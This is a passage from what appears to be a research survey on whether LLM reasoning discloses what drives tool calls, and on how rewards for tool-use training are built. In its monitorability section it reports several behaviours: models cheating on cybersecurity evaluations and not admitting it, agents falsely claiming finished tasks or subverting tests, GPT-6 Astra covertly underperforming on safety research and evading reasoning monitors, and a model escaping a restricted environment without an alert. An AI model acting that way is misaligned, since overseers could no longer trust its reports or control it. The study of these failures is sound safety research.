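DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.504 for position, so about half of its calls would have to move to other positions to be spread evenly. The average of the tool and position scores ranged from 0.249 for Qwen3 235B to 0.377 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4.1 mini. The strongest interpretable predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the query in meaning. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often.

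Training can create an influence of this kind. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. Every factual question began with a meaningless tag, `[WEB_INDEX_742]`. The researchers then added the tag to grade-school mathematics problems, where web search doesn't help. The trained model's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Before training, the tag had made almost no difference.

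Accuracy on those problems was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. Unnecessary searches barely reduced accuracy, so rewarding correct answers did little to discourage them.

The effect did not appear for every tool. Attaching tags that suggested Python code to the mathematics problems in training caused no comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. The model had improved steadily at the factual task but hardly at all at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue affects tool calls only once the model has learned to use the tool well. The tag's meaning also mattered, because code-like tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The explanation is plausible but has little support, because each result comes from a single training run.

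A reward penalty of 0.5 for each call that a judge model labeled unnecessary reduced the effect of the search-related tags to 0.3 points or less. The judge received the question and the call but not the model's reasoning, so a reward like this can correct the model's calls without making its reasoning explain them better.

These experiments show that the planted influence affects tool calls, but not whether the models' reasoning discloses it. Blankenstein and colleagues had their models write a short chain of thought before each call, but computed their bias scores from the calls alone. Yang and colleagues measured calls and accuracy, and did not check whether the reasoning mentioned the tag. Few published studies, if any, plant a cue, confirm that it changes the tool or its arguments, and then score the reasoning for disclosure. There is even less evidence about arguments, because these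 studies examine which tool the model chooses and not the values it sends to that tool.

Researchers could easily run the missing test by taking the queries for which rotating the list changes the chosen tool and reading what the model wrote each time. If the model said it chose the first tool for its better coverage, then gave the same reason for choosing a different tool once that one was listed first, the stated reason would be a rationalisation. A similar test for arguments could run the weather application with and without the Celsius sample and, whenever the unit changed, check whether the reasoning mentioned the sample.

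### Does leaving out the cue make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that planted-cue tests misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many factors at once, and a readable text can include only some of them. The text might leave out a hint and still accurately describe the considerations through which the hint influenced the answer. Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "faithful", since Barez and colleagues require faithful reasoning to be complete, but Zaman and Srivastava also have experimental evidence.

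They first reproduced the usual result. On three small models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning it produces, let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the reasoning that the hinted question produces, and let p_h be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaging over questions,

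direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they pasted the reasoning written under the hint's influence into a prompt without the hint. Mouseli and Moayedi performed the same kind of transplant between file histories.

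When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three question sets. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor still made the professor's answer more likely. The size of each effect depended on the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

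This is good evidence that the answer causally depended on the reasoning text and was not settled by the hint alone. It agrees with the finding in *Thought Branches* that hints can act through reasoning that doesn't name them. It is not evidence that the reasoning disclosed the hint, because a person reading c_h would still not learn about the professor.

A second line of evidence is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled each model's reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint (c is now a count), the score for one question is

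faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the average reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 with the professor hint. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and the metadata and black-square hints showed little improvement at any k.

They take the rise as a sign that models omit hints because they lack room. But the score counts a hint as disclosed if at least one of k samples mentions it, so the score rises with k. A model that mentions the hint in only a tenth of its samples would score about 0.8 at k = 16. A person approving a refund reads one passage of reasoning, so the relevant k is 1. The contrast between hints is more informative, although it could just mean that models mention professors more often than metadata.

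The judge that looked for mentions of hints was also inaccurate. According to human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a more practical defence of written reasoning in its *June August 2025 progress report*. It studied models that used clues to answer questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. The result fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that models must write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. A clue such as "The answer is A" needs no working out, and Anthropic acknowledged as a limit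 of its own study that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning.

The finding is reassuring about complicated misbehaviour, because an agent that had to decode a clue, plan several steps and carry them out would probably reveal in its reasoning what it was doing, even if it left out other influences.

An auditor often needs to know what the reasoning leaves out. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* mentions models that assess job applicants, in cases where the applicant's gender and ethnicity affect the assessment but don't appear in the reasoning. The stated reasons might all be real, in the sense that changing them would change the assessment. But whether the reasoning is called unfaithful or only incomplete, the auditor would still miss the most important fact, that an applicant with the same record but a different gender or ethnicity would have received a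 different assessment.

A model that doesn't mention a cue in its reasoning is not necessarily concealing the cue's influence, though. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* looked at the cases that most tests discard, in which a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67% to 76% of the total, and many models did not mention the cue there either. The cue had not changed the answer in these cases, so some models may simply tend not to discuss such material. An auditor can therefore infer even less from a model's silence, because the model may leave out a cue whether or not it had any effect.

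Most of the influences that researchers have found on tool choice are simple enough to affect a model without any written reasoning. For example, a model may favour the first tool in a list, prefer a description that echoes the query, or copy a unit from a sample. METR's result gives little reason to expect the model's reasoning to reveal these influences. An auditor who suspects one would learn more by reordering the tools or removing the sample and running the query again than by reading the reasoning.

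## Judgments by human readers, model judges and monitors

Few people who see a tool call can reorder the tools and run the query again. Most of them read the reasoning and make a judgment. Researchers have tested such judgments with volunteers, with expert annotators and with other language models. Their studies ask three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Is the reasoning easy to follow?
- Does it let a reader predict the call?
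- Does it reveal the facts that the reader needs?

The weather model's reasoning gave Celsius's wide use as the reason for choosing it, and the model then used Celsius in its tool call. The reasoning was easy to follow and the call was predictable, but the developer learned nothing about the Celsius sample in the instructions. A muddled note that mentioned the sample would have been more useful, though harder to read.

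### Reasoning that people find easy to read

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared what people like to read with what helps a model learn. The task was to work out which events happened at the same time, given a few facts about a person. They used four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek R1's original text, GPT-4o-mini's short summaries of that text, explanations GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's reasoning and answer, and correct traces that a program built by extracting the relevant facts.

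Four small models were fine-tuned on each kind of trace. Three of the four were most accurate after training on R1's original text, and the program's correct traces were among the least useful for training.

They then recruited 25 people for each kind of text (the paper's introduction gives a larger total than its methods section). Each person read five examples and rated statements about them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they answered questions about their workload from a standard NASA questionnaire, also on a scale from 1 to 5.

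| Statement or question | R1's reasoning | Summary | Later explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

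(The paper calls these figures medians, but the decimals look more like averages.)

Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them see why the model had answered as it did. The program's traces again scored highest, at 4.86, although no model had written them while working out an answer. R1's text, the only one of the four that a model had written while working out its answer, scored lowest. Participants were evidently rating how well the text justified the answer. They could check that against the facts, but they had no way to check what had produced the answer.

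The study files the second and third statements in the table under "faithfulness". Neither corresponds to consistency, causal dependence or disclosure.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces only to improve performance, and should produce explanations for users separately. The results don't support such a general rule. They come from one kind of simple question and models of at most eight billion parameters, and R1's text may have scored badly mainly because it is long. A separately written explanation would also need its own test of whether it reports the real causes. (Cheng and colleagues collected human ratings of R2IF's reasoning as well, which belong with the training experiments.)

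### Which step made the difference?

A reader can sometimes predict a call from the last line of the reasoning alone. The poker players in Wang's study, for example, nearly always made the move they had just announced. R2IF's ACE score tests a related property by giving the reasoning to a second model. But a reader who can predict the call may still not know which part of the reasoning led to it, and a developer needs to know that when debugging.

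Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether model judges can find the steps that matter. They measured each step's importance by its *advantage*, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from s. Q(s, a) is that chance after the model has also written a. To estimate these chances, the researchers let the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached that answer.

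At step 220 of a solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check. At step 305, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The later sentence uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The earlier one left that chance unchanged, although the two sentences look equally important.

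The main data came from three small Qwen3 models, which each answered 180 mathematics questions ten times. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps met this definition.

Four Qwen models of equal or larger size then read the solutions and rated every step's advantage from −1 to 1. Even a perfect judge could not have matched the measured values exactly, because 50 samples give only an estimate. To find the highest realistic score, the researchers used half of the samples to predict the labels from the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of that maximum on questions from the main benchmarks and a sixth on questions from another competition.

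Training the judges on measured advantages helped much more for wrong answers than for right ones. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. In solutions with right answers, the figure was 8% to 16%. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be easier because the model often invents them in the last step, so a judge can do well by always picking that step.

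Advantage does not measure whether a sentence is necessary. If a model always writes that the location must be in City, State form, the chance of a correct call already accounts for that sentence before it appears, so its advantage is zero even if the call would fail without it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference. It also applies to their remark that larger models and longer thinking help mainly by "solving" more problems before the response begins. The chance of success was high at the start of those responses, but the model might still have needed to write the reasoning to succeed.

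Another experiment used 100 stories about personal conflicts in which readers had agreed that the author was in the wrong. The model's responses contained a consequential step 58% of the time without a cue, compared with 15% with a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The cue had usually made the answer nearly certain before the reasoning started, so even a sentence that mentioned the cue typically didn't change the answer.

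The experiments did not include tool calls or human judges. People might identify the important steps better than these models did, although the geometry example gives little reason to expect that.

### Detectors compared with expert labels

Some researchers ask judges directly whether a piece of reasoning is faithful. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of more than 1,000 reasoning traces for testing such judgments. Four models wrote the traces while answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful.

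The experts looked for post-hoc rationalisation and for reasoning whose steps don't really connect to the question or answer. In practice they relied on visible signs, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their final agreement had a kappa of 81 to 97, where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement. They reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle, so it probably overstates how well two independent readers would agree.

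Shen and colleagues tested eleven automatic methods against these labels. Some edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, some used the model's token probabilities, and two used a model as a judge. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that the experts also called unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged. The table gives F1 for the judge that read each trace as a whole, with a random classifier's score in brackets.

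| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.7 (35.4) | 64.6 (37.0) | 71.2 (26.5) | 54.7 (25.0) |
| Misconceptions | 69.7 (42.7) | 76.1 (34.8) | 52.6 (28.6) | 50.9 (34.8) |
| Algebra | 67.8 (37.4) | 73.3 (40.7) | 54.5 (10.1) | 41.6 (13.6) |
| Biology | 79.2 (43.8) | 69.2 (46.8) | 50.6 (37.5) | 42.5 (20.3) |

The model judges usually did best. An exception was Gemini's biology answers, where removing reasoning steps and checking whether the answer changed scored 66.7, well above the judge's score.

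Shen and colleagues read the lower scores on the right as evidence that stronger models write more convincing misleading reasoning. Part of the drop occurs because unfaithful traces become rarer, which lowers F1 even if the detector is just as good. The random classifier's scores mostly fell too. The misconception questions provide a fairer comparison, because the random classifier scored 34.8 on both Qwen and Gemini. The judge's score still fell from 76.1 to 50.9 on those questions, so part of the drop is because detection became harder.

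The labels are a bigger problem. A transcript doesn't show whether the model reached its answer before writing the reasoning, and Shen and colleagues say they use visible signs as a substitute for the model's actual process. The experts may also have judged some traces unfaithful because the answers were wrong. They called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers, whereas Han and colleagues found only a weak link between accuracy and a score based on edits. The benchmark penalises an editing method whenever it disagrees with the readers, even when it correctly detects that the answer didn't depend on the text.

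### OpenAI's monitorability tests

A monitor's job is more limited than explaining a tool call. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) measured it with three kinds of test.

In **intervention tests**, researchers change something in the model's input, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the model. In one test, they add a personal attribute, such as gender, to the stored memories about a user and then request recommendations on subjects such as personal finance. The monitor has to detect whether the attribute affected the advice.

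**Process tests** use problems with only a few known ways to solve them. One problem asks for the speed of a particle called a muon, given how far it travels and how long it lives. Physicists listed three acceptable ways to solve it, each relying on named results from relativity. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find one of them in the model's reasoning.

**Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can label from the model's actions. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the checks, the model must have subverted them. In another set of tests, the tools fail or essential information is missing, and the monitor has to tell whether the model falsely claimed to have finished the task.

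The score for a monitor is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases the monitor flags among those that have the property. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share it doesn't flag among those that lack the property. Suppose an agent lies about a failed tool in 100 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that flags 90 of those runs and doesn't flag 855 of the other 900 has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.95. Its score is the product of the two, 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0.

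Unlike F1, g-mean² does not depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. If the agent lied in one run in 100 instead of one in ten and the monitor's true positive and true negative rates stayed the same, g-mean² would still be 0.855, but F1 would drop from 0.77 to 0.26.

Intervention tests must adjust for answers that would have matched the planted cue anyway. If a hint raises the share of answers that match it from 25% to 85%, it must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags at least that share receives the maximum sensitivity score. This rule is lenient, because the hint may have influenced more answers than the minimum. In the paper's example with these numbers, it influenced 94% of the matching answers.

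The adjustment can also count random variation as an effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in April and corrected this. They now use some samples to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. With this change, an apparent fall in monitorability on one test turned out to be noise.

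In the original study, a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. A monitor that read everything generally did best, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The tests with failing tools were an exception. In some of those runs, Guan and colleagues found that the model lied and its reasoning gave no sign of it. They suggest that claiming success takes so little thought that the model doesn't need to write about it, which is also true of most single tool calls.

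Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, and the score is not meant to measure faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication might leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that also knows this can still follow the calculation. Conversely, accurate reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. A better monitor can therefore raise the score without any change in the reasoning.

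### Less to read in 2026

Guan and colleagues found most models in 2025 fairly easy to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. When Astra misbehaved, its reasoning was less likely to contain evidence of it. OpenAI says many highly destructive actions would still be obvious without the reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to recognise from actions alone, because it looks like an honest mistake.

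According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, a news report on the system card, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls, with no written reasoning. The report describes them alongside tests in which OpenAI had told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, so these cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Readers of such runs have no reasoning to compare with the calls and can judge only the calls and their results.

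The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had seen something similar without telling models to avoid a monitor. It ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote barely any reasoning for the step that AISI flagged. When AISI asked the models afterwards, in less than half of cases they identified what they had done and said it was wrong.

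In AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The clearest figures are for mathematics without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

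This result makes Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard tasks less reassuring, because fewer tasks now exceed what a model can do without writing. But it only shows what Astra can do when it writes nothing, and a model that can manage without written reasoning may still rely on it when it has written some.

Models have also become better at following instructions about what their reasoning contains. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Financial Express reports success rates of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI also found improvement, but models struggled to keep following such instructions over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models shape their reasoning this way in real use.

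Monitors that read only actions have also become less reliable. In a simulated test of whether models would leave a restricted environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 reports that the figure comes from the weakest environment, excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and is for a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex operations.

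OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when the task was safety research. They built matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the description mentioned safety research and about 16% when it mentioned improving capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that in most of the sessions the researchers first noticed, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag it.

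The task description acted like a planted cue, though nobody had planted it deliberately. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence of strategy, and suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. The reasoning often contained brief ethical doubts, which hinted at the cause without stating it.

The decline has probably continued. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November system card, which says that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. Monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

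### What the judgments establish about causes

High readability ratings don't show what caused a tool call, as the ratings for the program's traces demonstrate. Agreement with expert labels shows that a detector finds the same flaws as the experts. A skipped step or a one-sided argument is a reason to suspect that the text didn't produce the call, but testing this would require editing the text and checking whether the call changes.

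Advantage measures how a step affects what the model does next. Judges who only read the text did poorly at estimating it. Researchers could apply this measure to tool calls by letting the model continue many times from just before and just after the sentence about the City, State rule, and comparing how often the argument is "San Francisco, CA". This resampling would provide evidence about whether the sentence influences the argument.

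OpenAI's three kinds of test differ in how much they show. In an intervention test, the researchers know the cause of any reliable difference in behaviour because they introduced it. A high score shows that a monitor can usually detect that influence from the reasoning, which is close to disclosure. It does not show that the reasoning behind any particular call is complete, or that it would reveal an influence nobody tested. A process test shows that the reasoning contains a method that could have produced the answer. For problems with very few solutions, this is good evidence that the model used that method, but it might have carried out the method internally as well as describing it.

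Outcome-property tests show what the model did, such as lying about a failed tool, but not why. That is enough for a monitor that has to block a fraudulent refund, but not for an auditor who wants to know why the model chose a particular customer or amount.

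## How rewards for tool calling are built

Training changes both how a model reasons and which calls it makes, in ways that depend on what earns a reward. A developer who wants reasoning that explains a call needs to express that goal as a score that software can compute for every attempt. Some existing scores only check that the model wrote some reasoning. Others grade the content of the reasoning, but a model can raise these scores without any test of whether the reasoning caused the call.

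### Scoring each attempt against its group

Most of the methods below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For each query, the policy produces a group of rollouts, or sampled attempts, each with its own reasoning and call. A scoring rule gives rollout i a reward r_i, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

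Adv_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + η)

Here μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Du and colleagues used "advantage" for the effect of one step on an answer. In GRPO, it measures how much better a whole rollout scored than the rest of its group.)

Training then makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. If ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the algorithm maximises the average of

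min(ρ × Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv)

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1, so moving ρ beyond that band in a single update does not increase the objective. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, whereas studies of tool calling often sample four or five.

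If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that query. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot credit the reasoning while penalising the call that followed it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores each step, but the main rewards for tool calling give one score to the whole rollout.

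### All or nothing

The simplest reward comes from *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*:

r = 1 if the format is correct and the call matches the reference; otherwise 0.

The reference is the call that the training data lists as correct. To match it, a call must have the same function and the same name and value for every argument, though the arguments can come in any order. The format is correct if one pair of tags encloses the reasoning and another pair encloses the call.

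The format check therefore covers only whether the reasoning is present and in the right place. But requiring the tags raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on BFCL from 81.94% to 84.82%. This suggests that writing something before the call helped, which agrees with Qi's finding that a short passage of reasoning improved function choice.

Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of reward in R2IF, with the stricter output format described earlier. When no available tool suits the query, the only correct output is a fixed sentence saying so.

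### Partial credit

Under a binary reward, a model that sends "San Francisco" without the state earns the same zero as one that calls a calculator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give credit for the parts that are right. Their reward adds a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score between −3 and 3:

r_correct = 6 × (r_name + r_param + r_value) / S_max − 3

- **r_name** is the number of tool names that the model's calls and the reference calls share, divided by the number of different names in the two sets together.
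- **r_param** measures the overlap of parameter names in the same way for each reference call, and adds up the results.
- **r_value** counts the parameters whose values match exactly.
- **S_max** is the highest total that the three could reach.

Suppose the reference for the weather query is one call with one argument, the location, so S_max is 3. A model that sends "San Francisco" gets the tool and parameter name right but the value wrong. Its correctness score is 6 × 2/3 − 3 = 1, and the format point brings its reward to 2, out of a maximum of 4.

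*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) applies a ToolRL-type reward to a model with more than a hundred billion parameters. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives 0.2 for a call that software can parse, up to 0.3 for function names and up to 0.5 for arguments, and deducts 0.1 for each surplus call. The 0.2 for format does not depend on the reasoning. Simply adding scores for names and arguments can reward correct arguments attached to the wrong tool, so *MATCH* (2026) scores the arguments only when the tool's name is right.

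Researchers disagree about whether partial credit helps. When Qian and colleagues replaced partial credit with a reward for an exact match of the whole set of calls, overall accuracy on BFCL fell from 46.2% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 44.1% to 36.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 53.0% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* reports the opposite for its 7-billion-parameter model. Giving 0.2 for the format and another 0.2 for the function name lowered average accuracy from 84.82% to 82.58%, which the paper attributes to the model earning the easier partial rewards without completing the call.

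The comparisons differ in more than model size. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* never gave partial credit for arguments, which contain most of the detail in a call. Small models may also need partial credit more, because they seldom get a whole call right, so a binary reward gives them little to learn from.

All these rewards ignore what the reasoning contains. Qian and colleagues also tried paying for the reasoning directly, by its length:

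r_length = min(L / 512, 1)

where L is the length of the reasoning and 512 is the target. The Qwen models duly wrote more. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its success at rejecting irrelevant tools collapsed from 56.4% to 4.5%. Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed. A reward for reasoning evidently has to depend on what the text contributes.

### R2IF's two rewards for content

Cheng and colleagues keep the binary reward and add two terms that depend on the content of the reasoning:

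r = 3 × r_format × r_correct + r_CER + r_SMV

Both r_format and r_correct are 0 or 1. The weight of 3 is meant to keep the softer terms from dominating training. Qian and colleagues found some evidence for weighting correctness heavily. When they scaled down their correctness score to count no more than the format score, accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points on all three models.

**CER**, the Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness Reward, uses a second model, the student. The student receives the query, the tools and the policy's reasoning, and writes the call itself. It does this five times, and v(R | Q, T) is the share of its calls that match the reference. The researchers measured the student's success rate without that reasoning in advance, as a baseline:

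r_CER = v(R | Q, T) − v_base(Q, T)

A negative score means that the reasoning left the student worse off.

The choice of student strongly affects how reasoning is scored. Cheng and colleagues tested three candidates on 200 examples, giving each model reasoning to continue from. Llama3.2-3B made the right call in 53.68% of the cases that needed one. The two Qwen models did so in less than 1%, because they nearly always answered that no function could help. Even excellent reasoning would have scored about zero with a Qwen student, so they chose Llama3.2-3B. The extra sampling lengthened each training step by 11.4% for a Llama3.2-3B policy and by 2.9% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

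**SMV**, the Specification-Modification-Value reward, compares the reasoning with a reference document. A language model wrote this document from the query, the tool descriptions and the correct call. For each argument, it copied any required format from the tool description (the specification) and described how to convert the user's words into that format (the modification), using at most 15 words for each. For the weather query, the specification would be "City, State (abbr)", and the modification might be "add the state abbreviation CA".

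The score for an argument p is

r_SMV(p) = (r_spec + r_mod + r_val) / 3

For r_spec and r_mod, a program measures how similar in meaning the policy's passage about the argument is to the reference text. Similarity below a threshold scores 0. The value term, r_val, is 1 if the argument appears in the call. SMV averages these scores over the arguments of each call, adds up the averages, and divides by the number of calls made or the number in the reference, whichever is larger. A call that doesn't match the reference exactly adds nothing to the total. When no tool fits the query, SMV compares the reasoning with a prepared explanation of why none fits.

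The value term, r_val, checks whether the call contains the argument. SMV scores only calls that already match the reference, so r_val is always 1 for those calls, whatever the reasoning contains. A third of the maximum SMV score is therefore an additional reward for a correct call.

### Four rollouts for the weather query

Suppose the policy answers "What's the weather in San Francisco?" four times, always in the correct format. The reference document covers one argument, the location, and the student's baseline success rate is 0.4.

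In two of the rollouts, the reasoning contains the City, State rule and an explanation that San Francisco becomes San Francisco, CA. With this reasoning, the student succeeds in four of five tries, so CER is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. In the other two rollouts, the reasoning contains only a note that the user wants the weather. The student then succeeds in two of five tries, so CER is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

One rollout of each kind sends "San Francisco, CA", and the other sends "San Francisco". If the full reasoning before the correct call has a similarity of 0.8 to the specification and 0.7 to the modification, its SMV score is (0.8 + 0.7 + 1) / 3 = 0.833. The thin reasoning before the other correct call misses both similarity thresholds, so its score is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/3.

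| Rollout | Binary part | CER | SMV | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call, full reasoning | 3 | 0.4 | 0.833 | 4.233 | 1.23 |
| Correct call, thin reasoning | 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 3.333 | 0.74 |
| Wrong call, full reasoning | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.87 |
| Wrong call, thin reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |

The mean reward is 1.992 and the standard deviation is 1.825, which gives the advantages in the last column. The binary part alone would have given advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The reasoning terms change these by at most 0.27, so the advantages still depend mostly on correctness. Training makes the thin reasoning in the second row more likely and the useful reasoning in the third row less likely, because each passage receives the same advantage as the call that followed it.

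The student's baseline doesn't affect the advantages, because it is the same for every rollout of a query and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the baseline were zero, each reward would be 0.4 higher and the advantages would be identical. GRPO therefore uses only differences in the student's success between rollouts. The baseline does affect ACE, the average CER over a test set, which Cheng and colleagues use to measure the quality of reasoning.

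### When every call is correct

Suppose all four rollouts send "San Francisco, CA", two after full reasoning and two after thin reasoning. A binary reward gives every rollout the same score, so the policy learns nothing. Under R2IF, the rollouts with full reasoning each get a reward of 4.233, and those with thin reasoning get 3.333. The mean is 3.783 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the advantages are 1 for full reasoning and −1 for thin reasoning.

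These are the same advantages that a binary reward gave to right and wrong calls in the mixed group, but they now come entirely from the reasoning terms. A correct call with thin reasoning had an advantage of 0.74 before and now has −1, so training makes that rollout less likely.

Groups in which every rollout is correct become common as the policy improves. If the policy answers a query correctly 90% of the time, all five rollouts in one of R2IF's groups will be correct about 59% of the time. The weight of 3 on the binary part doesn't help in these groups, because the binary part adds the same amount to every rollout's reward.

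Dividing by the standard deviation causes this magnification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this division gives larger advantages to questions on which the attempts vary little. It can also magnify noise. Suppose five correct rollouts contain equally good reasoning and get the same SMV score, but the student happens to succeed once more after one of them than after each of the others. That rollout's reward is 0.2 higher, so its advantage is 2 and the other four get −0.5 each. If the student's true success rate is 0.4, a success rate measured over five tries has a standard error of about 0.22, so a difference of 0.2 is often luck. In practice, differences in SMV would usually reduce this effect.

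Cheng and colleagues checked how stable CER is by changing the student's sampling settings, including the number of tries, and comparing the resulting rankings of 200 examples. The rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the original ones, although the score changed sign in roughly 10% to 15% of cases. This is reassuring for comparisons between queries, but GRPO compares rollouts of the same query. Those rollouts probably differ less, so chance can more easily change their order.

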